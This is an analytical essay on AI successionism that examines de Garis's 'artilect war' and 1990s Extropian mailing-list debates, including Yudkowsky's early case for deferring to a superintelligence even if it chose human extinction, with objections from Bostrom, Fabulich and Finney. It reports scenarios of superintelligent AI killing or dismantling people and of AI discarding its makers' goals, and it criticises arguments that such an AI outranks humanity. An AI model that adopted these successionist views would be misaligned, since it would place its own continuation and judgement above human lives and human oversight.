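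The 2008 paper describes how the war would start. Household robots become cleverer every year until people become afraid and form political parties. Assassins kill the heads of robot companies, and saboteurs burn the factories. The Terrans know they would lose to artilects, so they must strike before any exist. They seize the world government that de Garis expected by the middle of the century and begin to exterminate Cosmists and Cyborgs. But the Cosmists have followed the same reasoning and armed themselves.

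De Garis put the death toll in the billions, which he called "gigadeath". He extrapolated from the deaths in major wars: about 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are weak evidence for a trend, and the trend would indicate at most how deadly a great war would be, not whether people will fight one about AI. His argument about striking first is better. If one side believes that its enemy will soon become invincible, it has a reason to attack early, and the enemy has a reason to expect it.

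He also took votes at his lectures. He expected about one person in ten to side with the Cosmists, but usually close to half did. He suspected at first that people were voting at random, so he made his talks more frightening, but the vote hardly changed. He concluded that most people were torn, as he was. Votes by people who chose to attend a lecture on artificial brains are weak evidence of what humanity at large thinks, but they do suggest that the Cosmist position appealed to others besides him.

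### "Publicly I'm Terran"

De Garis spent about ten years presenting both sides, until friends accused him of hypocrisy for asking everyone but himself to choose. In the book he gave a divided answer, writing "publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist". He lay awake admiring what artilects might do, but he also had a recurring nightmare in which they killed his descendants. His second wife's mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and he asked himself whether his work would make him a worse monster than the Nazis.

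De Garis did not stop the work. He argued that for the next thirty or forty years smarter machines would mostly relieve people of dull and dangerous jobs, and that humanity could decide whether to build artilects when machines came close to the human level. Meanwhile he would raise the alarm, which he pointed out a pure Cosmist would not have done. But he also expected the economic and military pressure to build artilects to be almost irresistible by then, so it is unclear how much choice humanity would have.

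### The argument from rank

The Cosmist case in *The Artilect War* has six parts. Two, economic and military momentum, are predictions that nobody will be able to stop the research. A third, that people are born to strive, is also mostly a prediction. Another two are the awe that artilects inspire and the religious need they could satisfy in scientists who believe in no other god. These two explain why someone would want to build an artilect, but a Terran could feel the same awe and still refuse.

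What remains is the claim about value. De Garis never sets it out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. A being's moral worth rises with its intelligence.
2. Artilects would be many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.
3. So one artilect would be worth far more than all of humanity.
4. Therefore building artilects is worth the risk of human extinction.

De Garis thinks the extinction of humanity would be "less significant than not seeing the birth of the artilects". He admits that this sounds monstrous and that in human terms it is, but he holds the preference on successionist terms. He had gone further in 1990, when he asked whether humanity might have a "moral duty" to begin the next phase of evolution.

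In the essay, de Garis values one artilect at a trillion trillion trillion human beings. In the book, from the same year, he values it at a trillion trillion, which is a trillion times less. He derives neither figure, and he seems to have based both on the processing speeds. Even if worth rises with intelligence, it need not rise in proportion. Suppose, for illustration, that it rose with the number of zeros in the processing rate. A human would then score 16 and the asteroid-sized artilect 55, so the artilect would be worth between three and four people, far too few to justify trading six billion lives for it.

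The first premise is also hard to reconcile with how people regard ordinary differences in intelligence. If two sisters were drowning, one a medical researcher and the other a woman who never learned to read, hardly anyone would think the researcher's life was worth more because she was cleverer. A rescuer might save her first because she was about to find a cure, but that would be for her patients' sake, and an artilect could claim that kind of priority only if it did some good for somebody.

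A Cosmist could answer that everyone above a certain level of intelligence counts equally. Artilects would then be our equals, and the argument that they are worth more than us would fail. To keep that argument, the Cosmist would need a second threshold, above the cleverest human, at which worth jumps again. De Garis hints at one when he compares a human trying to appreciate an artilect's achievements to a mouse trying to study general relativity. But if we aren't intelligent enough to recognise what lies above this threshold, we can't know that it is worth dying for.

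Animals give the premise its best support. Most people would save a child before a mouse, presumably in part because of the child's mind. But besides being more intelligent than a mouse, a child can look forward to next summer, love particular people and dread losing them, and any of these capacities might explain why her death is worse. Intelligence usually accompanies such capacities in the animals we know, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them matters. De Garis also wrote that people have "no qualms" about killing mosquitoes or cattle, but many people do have qualms about killing cattle, for reasons unrelated to how intelligent they think cows are.

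A machine might be highly intelligent without being conscious. Suppose it proves theorems faster than all the world's mathematicians but feels nothing. Switching it off would be a loss to mathematics but no misfortune for the machine, whereas a dog with a broken leg has a claim on us for its own sake. De Garis hoped that artilects would be conscious, and thought that if computing power was not enough, engineers could copy the way an embryo grows a brain. But his calculations leave consciousness out. He says that an artilect could be "living the lives" of vast numbers of people in a second, but he counts only bit flips, and a computer multiplying large numbers could reach the same total without living any life. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss when an AI has moral status separately from what happens when it becomes more intelligent than people.

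### The bacteria and the big picture

De Garis's favourite illustration is a story about an extraterrestrial who visits the Earth three billion years ago. It alters the DNA of every bacterium so that none can ever evolve into a larger creature, which means there will be no animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. He suggests that if this would have been a tragedy, even though the larger creatures that did evolve have eaten "zillions" of bacteria, then a decision never to build artilects would be one too.

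The story makes it plausible that a universe can gain from new kinds of mind, but it is less helpful on extinction. Bacteria are still here in enormous numbers, many of them inside us, so the history he appeals to is one of coexistence. The bacteria that larger creatures ate also had no plans or fears, so we can enjoy the symphony without owing them anything. The deaths of billions of people, who do have plans and fears, would be a different kind of loss.

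De Garis gave most weight to what he called the "Big Picture" argument, which holds that people live for eighty years on one planet among a trillion trillion stars, so they have "zero significance" on the cosmic scale. But an artilect the size of an asteroid would also be tiny on that scale. De Garis also thought it almost certain that countless other civilisations had already built artilects. If he was right, the universe already has many godlike minds, and our failure to add one more would matter little on the cosmic scale.

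### Being worth more and being allowed to kill

Even if an artilect would be worth more than all of us, that would only be a reason to prefer that it exist, and would not permit it to kill people or its builders to endanger everyone else. De Garis uses the gap in intelligence to argue both that artilects would be precious and that they would be dangerous, but the two points are independent. When he says that artilects might swat us like mosquitoes, he is predicting how they would behave, and they might be as wrong about our worth as people may be about the worth of cattle.

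In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, starts from a similar gap in intelligence and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He regards ethics as a social contract that has gradually moved towards human equality, which was possible partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence. He fears that machines will end that rough equality, so he wants a political movement to regulate the motives that designers give them. De Garis would reply that no one can keep the motives of a machine fixed if it rewrites itself. Although that is a reason to fear such a machine, it doesn't show that the machine is worth more than a person.

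De Garis described the choice as binary, since building artilects means accepting the risk of extinction. In 1990 he had considered a third option, sending the Cosmists to a distant planet where they could build their machines and "suffer the consequences", though he worried that the artilects might come back. Still, the proposal reflects the fact that Cosmists have a better right to risk their own lives than other people's, a distinction the argument from rank cannot account for.

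The arithmetic would also justify far more than a risk. If one artilect is worth a trillion trillion people, then a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating it is worth a trillion people, and we should accept the certain death of everyone alive for that chance. De Garis shows no sign of believing this. He wanted humanity to have the opportunity to say no, and he woke up sweating at the thought of his descendants' deaths.

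### The later case for cosmic growth

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that appeared in 2022, makes a similar appeal to the cosmos with much less anguish. Its founders, writing under pseudonyms, argued from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into systems that capture and use more energy. They saw life, intelligence and markets as products of this tendency and wanted people to speed it up. They professed no particular loyalty to biological forms of intelligence. Many of their supporters simply want faster growth and fewer regulations, and expect people to benefit.

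De Garis values individual minds of enormous power, while the accelerationists value the growth of a whole civilisation. They avoid his dubious claim about how many humans an artilect is worth, but they need a reason to think that what the universe tends to do is good, since it also tends towards burnt-out stars. Energy use is a poor measure of value too, because the sun releases far more energy than any civilisation and nobody thinks it matters more than people do.

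### What the Extropians made of him

The Extropians knew about de Garis by August 1997, when *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarised an interview he had given to *Wired*. Finney compared him with Moravec and noted that de Garis foresaw violence sooner than Moravec did. He added that de Garis, who was working on a brain of a million neurons, had "a ways to go before his machines take over".

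Two years later den Otter (1999), in *Artilects & stuff*, quoted a passage about the coming war, remarking that it was probably familiar to most members. "Guess I am a Terran then", he added, though he thought that sounded a bit Luddite. Spike Jones asked which team someone should join who thought artilects were very dangerous but impossible to stop for ever, so that responsible people had to develop them carefully. Yudkowsky proposed the "Grown-Ups Team", for people who believed AIs were extremely dangerous but less so than humans. He also accused de Garis of imagining that the two camps would settle their dispute in a planetary debate. The accusation is odd, because the passage den Otter had quoted predicts billions of deaths.

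The list discussed de Garis again in June 2000, after a television documentary featured him. Moss (2000) had come across it at two in the morning, and in *Hugo de Garis* described the skulls, the bomb and de Garis looking serious beside his machine. Yudkowsky (2000) thought that de Garis and Bill Joy both enjoyed acting concerned in front of cameras, and asked, "What planet did these guys grow up on?" A month earlier, E. Shaun Russell, who had met de Garis at a party, had doubted that anyone who truly feared human extinction would be trying to build superior AI. Russell underestimated how divided a person can be, as *The Artilect War* shows.

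Anders Sandberg was fairer to de Garis, finding the conflict cartoonish but crediting him with thinking ahead about what AI would mean for philosophy and ideology. By January 2001 Sandberg was less patient, and complained that de Garis was promoting a "simplistic YES!/NEVER! shouting match" that could help bring about the war de Garis predicted. De Garis had the same fear. He wrote that a shiver ran up his spine as he set down the Cosmist arguments, because he knew how often a professor's doctrine had ended in war.

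Brian Atkins wanted to discuss how far anyone could manage the risk, how it compared with the risks of not developing AI, and who should build the first one. Moss came closest to the argument from rank. He called it "needless discrimination" to fear a mind because it was artificial, and disliked the comparison of a more capable mind with a nuclear weapon. He allowed that the fear might be legitimate if resources were scarce, but even then, he asked, "who is more likely to use them effectively?" Moss was treating ability as a claim to resources, though he did not say that anyone should die as a result.

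In these posts, people used some of de Garis's vocabulary and were often irritated by him, but none of them adopted his valuation of artilects. They argued mostly about his manner and his forecast. In the January 2001 post that prompted Finney's argument from parenthood, Fehlinger imagined that the extermination of humanity in such a war might be a barely visible dip in a graph of rising computing power. The novelist Charlie Stross replied that he would be "surprised and offended" if anyone proposed a Singularity that required the human species to get out of the way. Six weeks later de Garis published his essay ranking human extinction as a lesser loss than that of the artilects. Fehlinger soon granted that mentioning de Garis had perhaps been "a bit misleading", since his main example of indifference to humanity's fate had been a member of the list, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

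## The 1998 argument that superintelligence comes before human survival

In 1998, Yudkowsky argued that nobody yet knows what is worth pursuing, so the best thing anyone can do is build a mind capable of finding out and then accept its answer, even if the answer is that humanity should cease to exist. His argument did not rely on kinship with machines or on the idea that greater minds are worth more.

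In September 1998, Yudkowsky recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) that after reading Vinge he had been sure "the Powers will be ethical", and had taken this to mean that he would survive and become a Power himself. He was still sure they would be ethical, but now thought they might take people apart for spare atoms, since simple efficiency might require it. He was prepared for himself, those he loved and the whole human race to die painfully. He even counted the unpleasantness in the theory's favour, because he thought a good philosophy should contradict the person who holds it. That is some protection against wishful thinking, but it doesn't show that the theory is true.

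Yudkowsky also offered some consolations in the September post. He wrote that every earlier generation has died, that humanity will certainly be gone in a billion years, and that some generation will eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction. He asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die "giving birth to something greater". This is close to Moravec's view, and he took for granted that what followed humanity would be greater. By December he had an argument that did not depend on that assumption.

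### Starting from nothing

On 2 December Yudkowsky (1998) told another member, Paul Hughes, that he did not trust the goals people are born with. Evolution had shaped them for life in hunter-gatherer tribes, and they served evolution's purposes rather than ours. He said that a man who puts his own survival first is "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings", even if he thinks he is being shrewd. He thought fun was arbitrary in the same way. Yudkowsky suspected that our goals stand for something real, much as the things we see usually correspond to physical objects. Having the wrong goal would then be like hallucinating, or like believing that the sun and the moon are the same size. He said that his own highest goal, the Singularity, came from a "tight logic chain of minimal length", and he challenged anyone to produce a shorter one without assuming what they were trying to prove.

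Alejandro Dubrovsky asked what the chain was, and Yudkowsky (1998) set it out the next day. In outline it runs:

1. Start with no goals and no values.
2. Either at least one goal has value or none does. If none does, it makes no difference what anyone chooses, so this possibility drops out of every choice. We can therefore act as if some goal has value, without knowing which.
3. A superintelligence could find out what the valuable goal is, and would pursue it.
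4. So creating a superintelligence has positive value.

The second step is easiest to check in symbols. Let *p* be the probability that some goal has value, and let V(*a*) be the value of an action *a* if so. If no goal has value, every action is worth zero. The expected value of an action is then:

EV(*a*) = *p*·V(*a*) + (1 − *p*)·0 = *p*·V(*a*)

If *p* is 0.9, an action with V = 10 scores 9 and an action with V = 4 scores 3.6. If *p* is 0.01, they score 0.1 and 0.04. The first action scores higher in both cases, and it would for any *p* above zero, because *p* multiplies both values equally. Someone who is almost certain that life is meaningless should therefore make the same choices as someone who is almost certain that it isn't. All actions tie only if *p* is exactly zero, and a person who believes it is zero has no reason to do anything. Yudkowsky added that none of this proves that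 any goal has value.

Like Pascal's wager, the argument recommends acting on a possibility without believing in it. Pascal needed an infinite reward to outweigh the chance that God does not exist, but Yudkowsky did not need a large reward, because the alternative he considered gave all actions the same value. This step is valid as long as every possibility he left out also gives all actions the same value.

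Yudkowsky meant the reasoning to apply to machines as well as people. A seed AI would need some way of choosing before it knew what was worth doing, and he had designed an "Interim Goal System" for this. In *Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky 1999), he contrasted this kind of AI with an imaginary one of Bostrom's, which would start with the goal of maximising joy and never have to justify it. *Singularity Analysis* applies the cancellation to superintelligences too. A superintelligence might become certain that all goals have zero value and stop. Yudkowsky gave this a moderate probability, but said he would not worry about it while the probability was below 100%.

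### Finding the goal and pursuing it

The third step contains two claims about the world, which Yudkowsky thought very probable but too complex to defend in an email. In his summary to Dubrovsky, he admitted he had no idea what life was for. He expected a superintelligence to be able to work it out, or at least knew of no other way to get the answer. He also expected it to do what was right, or at least couldn't imagine what else it would do.

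Both fallbacks are much weaker than the original claims. Even if finding the answer requires a superintelligence, having one may not be enough. And a programmer's inability to imagine what else a vast mind would do is weak evidence about what it would do.

*Singularity Analysis* gives a fuller reason for the second claim. It argues that a mind rewriting itself will tend to lose goals that have no rational support, because truths are more stable than lies under close examination, and Yudkowsky regarded moral questions as questions of truth. He saw an 85% chance that there was a point beyond which rational goals were certain to win, and thought they would almost certainly win even without one. Bostrom challenged this belief on 6 and 7 December, and by 2004 Yudkowsky was calling his belief in "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" a mistake.

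Even if both claims are true, the conclusion also assumes that morality is a goal for how the universe should turn out. Knowledge and power are useful for almost any such goal, whether it is the spread of joy or the existence of what Yudkowsky later called "some kind of exotic knot of energy", so someone who doesn't know the goal has a reason to build a superintelligence. But if the correct morality forbids gambling with other people's lives without their consent, the builders would do wrong by switching the machine on, and they could learn this from it only afterwards.

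Yudkowsky excluded such moralities almost without noticing, by defining moral questions as those we settle by assigning relative values to different states of the universe. That definition makes morality a matter of outcomes, but many people believe that some ways of treating others are wrong whatever the outcome. They may be mistaken, but someone who claims to start with no values can't begin by assuming that they are.

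### Externalism

Yudkowsky gave the name Externalism to two assumptions that he thought people needed in order to debate morality rationally:

- Moral questions have real answers, which are the same for every observer and do not depend on anyone's opinion.
- "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you."

Yudkowsky used "a real answer" to mean a theorem, a law of nature or a physical object that matched our goals closely enough for our moral ideas to count as imperfect approximations to it. He expected the answer to be as strange as quantum physics. In January 1999 he told the list that asking what he should do now was the same kind of question as asking for the mass of a particle.

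Yudkowsky did not claim to know that such answers exist. The following day he wrote, "I don't necessarily _believe_ in objective morality", but said his best course was to act as if he did. He had explained to Dubrovsky that if there were no objective answers, he could do whatever he wanted and nobody could truthfully call him wrong, and he wanted to behave as if there were.

This defence is much weaker than the cancellation, because anyone else can use it too. If there are no objective answers, a mother who wants her children to grow up cannot be wrong either, and she has a strong reason to stop Yudkowsky. He had justified his behaviour to himself, but he had given people who wanted something else no reason to accept it.

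The second assumption, more than any other, allows for human extinction. If we knew that human survival was good, we could reject any verdict against it in advance. Yudkowsky did let people assign probabilities to moral claims, as scientists do to hypotheses, so he did not assume total ignorance. But he took no value as given. He complained that utilitarians assume happiness is good, whereas an Externalist starts with every goal at zero and wants "a chain of logic leading right back to a blank slate".

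A member had objected in that thread that every definition of objective morality seemed circular. Yudkowsky suggested defining it as "the set of choices made by an SI" (superintelligence). The day before, he had described objective morality as an unknown physical object that roughly corresponds to human goals and motivates superintelligences. On either definition, a superintelligence that knows its own mind is almost bound to be moral. The definitions support the claim that it would do what is right, but only by making that claim empty. If its choices are right merely because a superintelligence made them, we have no more reason to welcome them than to welcome the decisions of whoever is strongest.

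He may have had a better argument in mind, since he added that superintelligences would either all make the same choice or at least all rule some choices out. Agreement among independent minds is often evidence that they have discovered something true, but it can have other causes. Moravec, for example, expected competition to make all long-lived civilisations alike, which would not by itself show that they had found the moral truth.

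### What he was prepared to accept

In *Singularity of another kind*, Hughes (1998) had answered that, whatever the logic, he would choose life over death. On 4 December Yudkowsky replied that he had never proposed to exterminate humanity himself. He was only willing to accept that extermination "may be the ethically correct thing to do". He would defer to the opinion of superintelligence even if he knew that everybody would die as a result. He added that he would hardly be disappointed if people could grow slowly into Powers instead.

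He thought that if meaning and reality exist, the Singularity was 98% likely to be a good thing, but human awareness was only 40% likely to be one. Without that condition, his confidence in the reasoning was about 92%, slightly below his confidence that he had conscious experiences. He was much less sure that a Singularity would happen, and gave it a 30% to 80% chance.

The first two numbers are probabilities that something is good at all, and do not measure how good it would be. A 40% chance of something wonderful can easily be worth more than a 98% chance of something mildly pleasant. The figures also concern different kinds of good. Yudkowsky valued the Singularity as a means of finding and doing what is right. If human awareness is good, he would expect a superintelligence to recognise that and preserve it, so the Singularity and human awareness could conflict only if human awareness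 turned out to be worth less than what would replace it.

The 98% is still remarkably high for someone with no idea what morality requires. It can only come from his confidence in the third step, which he had not yet given the list much reason to share.

In the same post, Yudkowsky imagined a time traveller who could either make the Cro-Magnons wipe out the Neanderthals or stop them from doing so, and asked which you would choose. He knew of no question more morally ambiguous, and said he wouldn't decide unless he had to. Scientists still disagree about how the Neanderthals died out, but the example works as a hypothetical. De Garis should have found it easy if he followed his own ranking of minds and the Cro-Magnons were the more intelligent species. Yudkowsky's hesitation suggests that he did not think a greater mind was automatically entitled to replace a lesser one.

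His position is therefore an unusual form of successionism. He thought people should create a superintelligence, and that it would be permissible for humanity to end if the superintelligence decided on it. He had not settled on a prediction of what it would decide, and he did not himself prefer that humanity be replaced. *Singularity Analysis* reduces the matter to three questions: whether superintelligences will need our atoms, whether they will value humans, and whether they will upgrade us by force if they do value us.

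| Do they need our atoms? | Do they value humans? | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | They die |
| Yes | Yes | They become superintelligent or stay human for ever, whichever is more efficient |
| No | Yes | They become superintelligent at once, if the superintelligences use force, or live in a simulated world until they "grow up" |
| No | No | They probably get all the computing capacity they want, or are left alone |

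Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and said the arguments changed every month. By March 1999 he was calling the Powers' treatment of humanity "a fifty-fifty coinflip".

In January he wrote, "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them", and added that it would be megalomaniac to expect special treatment in return. In March he considered whether the Powers might keep a few humans alive so as not to frighten other species away from their own Singularities. Even if only one species in a septillion could find out, he thought it would be logical for the Powers to spend an octillionth of their resources on this. In that case, he said, he would kill himself to free up his share, unless even that might frighten another species away.

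But Yudkowsky would not break ordinary moral rules to bring about a superintelligence. He told Bostrom on 4 December, "For me, the ends cannot justify the means". He argued that any being short of superintelligence was still bound by the game theory of social cooperation. He also said he would not be responsible for what an ethical superintelligence did, even if he had built it and correctly predicted its actions.

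That denial is hard to accept. A witness who hands a suspect over to a fair court is not to blame for the sentence, because the court has authority over the suspect and the witness doesn't know what it will decide. Nobody had given Yudkowsky's machine authority over the human race. And if he had correctly predicted that it would kill everyone, then by building it he would have been deciding that everyone should die, even though he said humans should not decide whether humanity should survive.

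### Fabulich and value for one person

The second step allows for two possibilities, that some goal has value and that none does. In March 1999, Fabulich (1999) objected in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that there was a third, that some goals might have value to one agent and to nobody else. Philosophers call this agent-relative value, which gives one agent a reason to act without giving every other agent the same reason. A father, for instance, has a reason to sit up all night with his sick daughter that a stranger does not have.

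Fabulich gave the example of an AI that breaks him down for spare parts. The AI may consider this result good, while he may consider it bad. If value is agent-relative, both are correct, and two rational, moral beings can rightly be in direct conflict. Fabulich expected the AI to win such a conflict, so he would be correct not to help anyone build it.

To include this possibility, the formula needs another term. Let *p* now be the probability that objective value exists, *r* the probability that value is only agent-relative, and S(*a*) the value of the action to the person choosing:

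EV(*a*) = *p*·V(*a*) + *r*·S(*a*) + (1 − *p* − *r*)·0

Suppose that not building the superintelligence scores zero. Suppose also that building it scores 10 objectively, because it will pursue whatever is truly good, but −100 for Fabulich, because it will take him apart for materials.

| *p* | *r* | *p*·V | *r*·S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | −10 | −7 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 9 | −1 | +8 |

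He should refuse to build it given the first pair of probabilities and go ahead given the second. The numbers are illustrative, but with these values the answer changes whenever *r* rises above a tenth of *p*. The nihilist possibility still doesn't affect the choice. But Yudkowsky can no longer act as if objective value were certain, because the choice now depends on how likely it is.

The sum also requires V and S to be on the same scale, which is open to dispute. V measures how good something is from no particular point of view, S measures how good it is for Fabulich, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. Yudkowsky ran into a similar difficulty in September 1999, when den Otter gave 10 points to creating a Singularity and being killed by it, and infinitely many to living forever. Yudkowsky replied that he gave the first 20 points and the second 5, and asked, "Who wins?"

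If no common scale exists, the totals in the table are meaningless, but the original argument still fails. A world without value cancelled out of the comparison because no action in it is better than any other. If value is agent-relative, some actions are still better than others for a given agent. To Fabulich, ending up as spare parts is plainly worse than being left alone, whatever units he uses.

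Yudkowsky replied the same morning that he did not want to go over the matter again, because the section Fabulich had read was out of date. He had since separated the Interim Goal System from objective morality. The AI now assumed only that one option in any choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished.

The new design may be better engineering, since the AI can start choosing before anyone has settled whether morality is objective. But it doesn't answer Fabulich's objection. He was afraid of an AI that did what was most correct to the AI. Objective morality had been the reason to think such an AI's conclusions would also have authority over him, and the new design no longer relied on it.

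### Finney and the infinity of moralities

Finney (1998) challenged the first assumption of Externalism. He asked the list to imagine a simple artificial creature that has to choose what to do. He suggested that a moral system for this creature is a procedure that ranks its possible actions from best to worst in every situation. Any computer program that produces such a ranking would count, including many that most people would call immoral. There are infinitely many programs, so there are probably infinitely many moral systems. Finney asked what could single out one of them as absolute, and whether an absolute moral system really existed.

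Yudkowsky replied that "the only honest answer is 'I don't know'". He pointed out that reality raises the same puzzle. There are endless possible descriptions of the world, our perceptions are often wrong, and every statement needs another to support it, yet we believe that one description is true. He saw no good reason why either objective reality or objective morality should exist, but he hoped for an explanation of both "somewhere on the level from which you and I look like goldfish".

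The comparison is partly fair. Most people believe in an external world without being able to refute the sceptic, so being unable to prove that morality is objective isn't a serious problem. But we can test descriptions of the world. If two hikers disagree about whether a bridge will hold, one of them can walk onto it. Yudkowsky had no comparable test for moral systems, and he had already refused to trust the moral feelings that might have provided one.

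This is also a problem for the third step. A superintelligence can search through possible answers far faster than we can, but searching faster or more widely doesn't help without a test for recognising the right one. Yudkowsky might reply that we would need the superintelligence partly to find that test. That is possible, but we would still have no evidence that the test exists.

Yudkowsky soon sent a second reply explaining why he hoped that one morality was correct. If all choices are equally right, he asked, why do you get up in the morning? Answering that the right choice depends on your system would not help, he argued, because you would then need a reason to choose that system over one in which you jump off a building. If nothing distinguished the systems, he would have no guidance, so he acted on the assumption that something did.

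This is the same cancellation, and Fabulich's later objection applies to it. People get up in the morning because they want breakfast or because the baby is crying. Yudkowsky would call these desires evolution's puppet strings, but they still guide people's actions and give them strong reasons not to jump off buildings. Finney could believe that no moral system is absolute and still have many reasons to act.

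### Bostrom and what we already know

Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, called the argument interesting but unsound, because he thought the second assumption of Externalism was false. He argued that we can know something about the moral facts without knowing them in detail or with certainty. Probably everyone on the list, he said, knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. They could write down many more moral statements they all agreed on, and he asked whether Yudkowsky thought they were victims of a huge illusion.

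If we already know some moral truths, we can't leave every moral question to a future machine. Bostrom imagined a case in which postponing the Singularity by one year would dramatically increase the chance that everyone alive would survive it, and he felt pretty sure that waiting would be right. He still thought it wise for humanity to improve its ability to work out what to do next, ultimately by building a superintelligence. But he also thought it good for the people now alive to become superintelligent themselves, and that this could create obligations about when and how to proceed.

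Bostrom also anticipated the objection that our wish to survive is an arbitrary product of evolution. He replied that the laws of physics may be arbitrary in some sense too, but they are no less real. He added that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, so it would not be surprising if their meaning had something to do with human concerns.

Yudkowsky conceded that his argument would fail if the second assumption was wrong, or if a radio message containing the meaning of life arrived from the stars. He also conceded that he should have distinguished absolute knowledge from probable knowledge. He would not say he knew that torture for fun was wrong, but he put the probability that it was "not right" at 90% or more. He allowed that intensity of experience might be the ultimate good, or that the torturer's joy might count and the victim's pain might not. He thought these ideas unlikely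 enough that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer.

He replied to the claim that morality might be tied to human concerns by saying he feared that our morality was wrong, not just arbitrary. He rewrote Bostrom's paragraph as someone might have written it five hundred years earlier about the shape of the Earth. This imagined writer grants that our opinion that the Earth is flat may be an arbitrary effect of our history, but doesn't see why that matters. The writer adds that "real" and "true" are words in a human language, so it is no surprise if their meaning has something to do with human concepts.

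Educated people in 1498 knew that the Earth was round, but the parody would work with any mistaken belief from the past. It succeeds against the remark about language, because a belief does not become true by being built into the way people talk. If there is an objective morality, our words could fail to match it.

It is much weaker against Bostrom's main point. People discovered the shape of the Earth by noticing that ships disappear hull first and that the Earth casts a round shadow on the Moon. They trusted these observations enough to give up a belief that conflicted with them, without deciding that they knew nothing about the world. Those who gave up human sacrifice presumably relied on other moral beliefs in much the same way, such as the belief that it is terrible to kill a frightened child. Past errors are a reason to check each moral belief against the others rather than reject them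 all at once.

Bostrom's argument also didn't require certainty. On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) quoted him saying that nothing in it changed if one put it in terms of probability. Yudkowsky replied that in that case it no longer contradicted his own argument, and wrote, "I think we're basically in agreement here". But the probabilistic version is still a problem for Yudkowsky. He thought there was a 40% chance that human awareness was good, so a large increase in everyone's chance of survival should have been worth something to him, even though he thought it more likely that human awareness wasn't good.

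Yudkowsky told Bostrom that he didn't morally care when the Singularity happened, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so, since the universe had already gone fifteen billion years without one. He cared how a delay would affect the chance of its happening at all. If the year's delay left that chance unchanged, he had no reason to refuse it.

He did mention one real drawback of delay, that 150,000 people die every day. That is about 55 million a year, or a little under 1% of the six billion people then alive. If a superintelligence would have saved those people, a year's delay would have to raise everybody's chance of survival by about one percentage point to make up for their deaths. Bostrom had stipulated a dramatic increase, which would easily be enough.

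Yudkowsky also answered that humans should leave the question to superintelligences (SIs). He argued that if human survival is truly moral, they will reach that conclusion too and act on it. "Why not leave the moral obligations to the SIs", he asked, instead of imposing our own guesses on them? But Bostrom was asking what to do before there was a superintelligence to consult. If a hasty launch killed everybody, a superintelligence might later conclude that they should have lived, but it would be too late to save them.

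### The argument from urgency

Yudkowsky's reason for hurrying was therefore practical. He had told Hughes that the tools for destroying the world were getting cheaper, and that advanced nanotechnology would let a single person do it. Delay would not remove any of these dangers, and would give people longer to blow themselves up with the weapons they already had.

In March 1999, Yudkowsky described the argument from altruism as a supplement to this "basic and very practical theory". He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to become superintelligent, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. The same day, he argued that people had a better chance of getting whatever they wanted if they created an AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. He compared creating an AI to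 a coin flip, and thought a happy outcome from it was an order of magnitude likelier than all other happy outcomes combined.

This argument appeals to what Fabulich himself wants rather than to an unknown objective good, so it doesn't support successionism. Someone who builds an AI because it is humanity's best hope of surviving has put human survival first, and should change course if the AI looks likely to kill everyone.

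The argument also depends heavily on forecasts, and 2015 passed without the war. Even in 1999, the danger alone did not make speed the better choice. Suppose that a year of careful work would raise the odds of good treatment from 50% to 60%, but with a 5% risk that people destroy themselves in the meantime. Waiting would then give humanity a 57% chance of good treatment, up from 50%. Yudkowsky assumed that no such work could improve the odds, because he expected a superintelligence to discard any goals its makers had given it. Den Otter, to whom he was writing, had a different objection to the 50% gamble. He wanted no Singularity at all unless he was the one who transcended.

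## The objection from personal survival: becoming posthuman or being replaced

Den Otter's insistence on transcending in person was selfish, and he didn't pretend otherwise, but it followed from ideals that most Extropians shared. The movement had promised its members longer lives, greater minds and more freedom. If a superintelligence replaced the members, it would enjoy these things in their place.

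### The Extropian Principles

*The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) lists seven principles: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. More's post *Extropian Principles 3.0* (1998) was still inviting comments that October, six weeks before Yudkowsky set out his case for deferring to a superintelligence. The Principles call for "an indefinite lifespan" and describe humanity as "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". On its own, the second phrase could have come from Moravec, whose *Mind Children* is among the ten books More recommends first.

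But More meant a change that people would make to themselves. In the version he posted to the list in 1996, he defines posthumans as "persons of unprecedented physical, intellectual, and psychological capacity" and expects Extropians to turn themselves into such persons. Believing that humanity is a transitory stage in this sense gives people no reason to welcome an AI that would destroy and replace them.

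The Principles also restrict how people may pursue progress. They reject coercion even for the supposed good of the whole, and say that Extropians want neither to rule nor to be ruled. More contrasts practical optimism with faith, by which he means confidence that an outside force, such as God, the state or extraterrestrials, will solve our problems. Yudkowsky's deference to superintelligence resembles faith in this sense. He could reply that he was working hard to build the superintelligence, whereas the faithful wait passively. Yet Yudkowsky (1998) told Hughes that once it existed, he would have "handed over the responsibility".

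An Extropian could therefore hope to become posthuman and fight any machine that tried to replace him, without contradicting himself. The Principles are less helpful against machines that outcompete people peacefully. Someone who followed them would prefer exchange to compulsion, so he might hate being left unable to afford to live but have no obvious right to stop the machines from competing.

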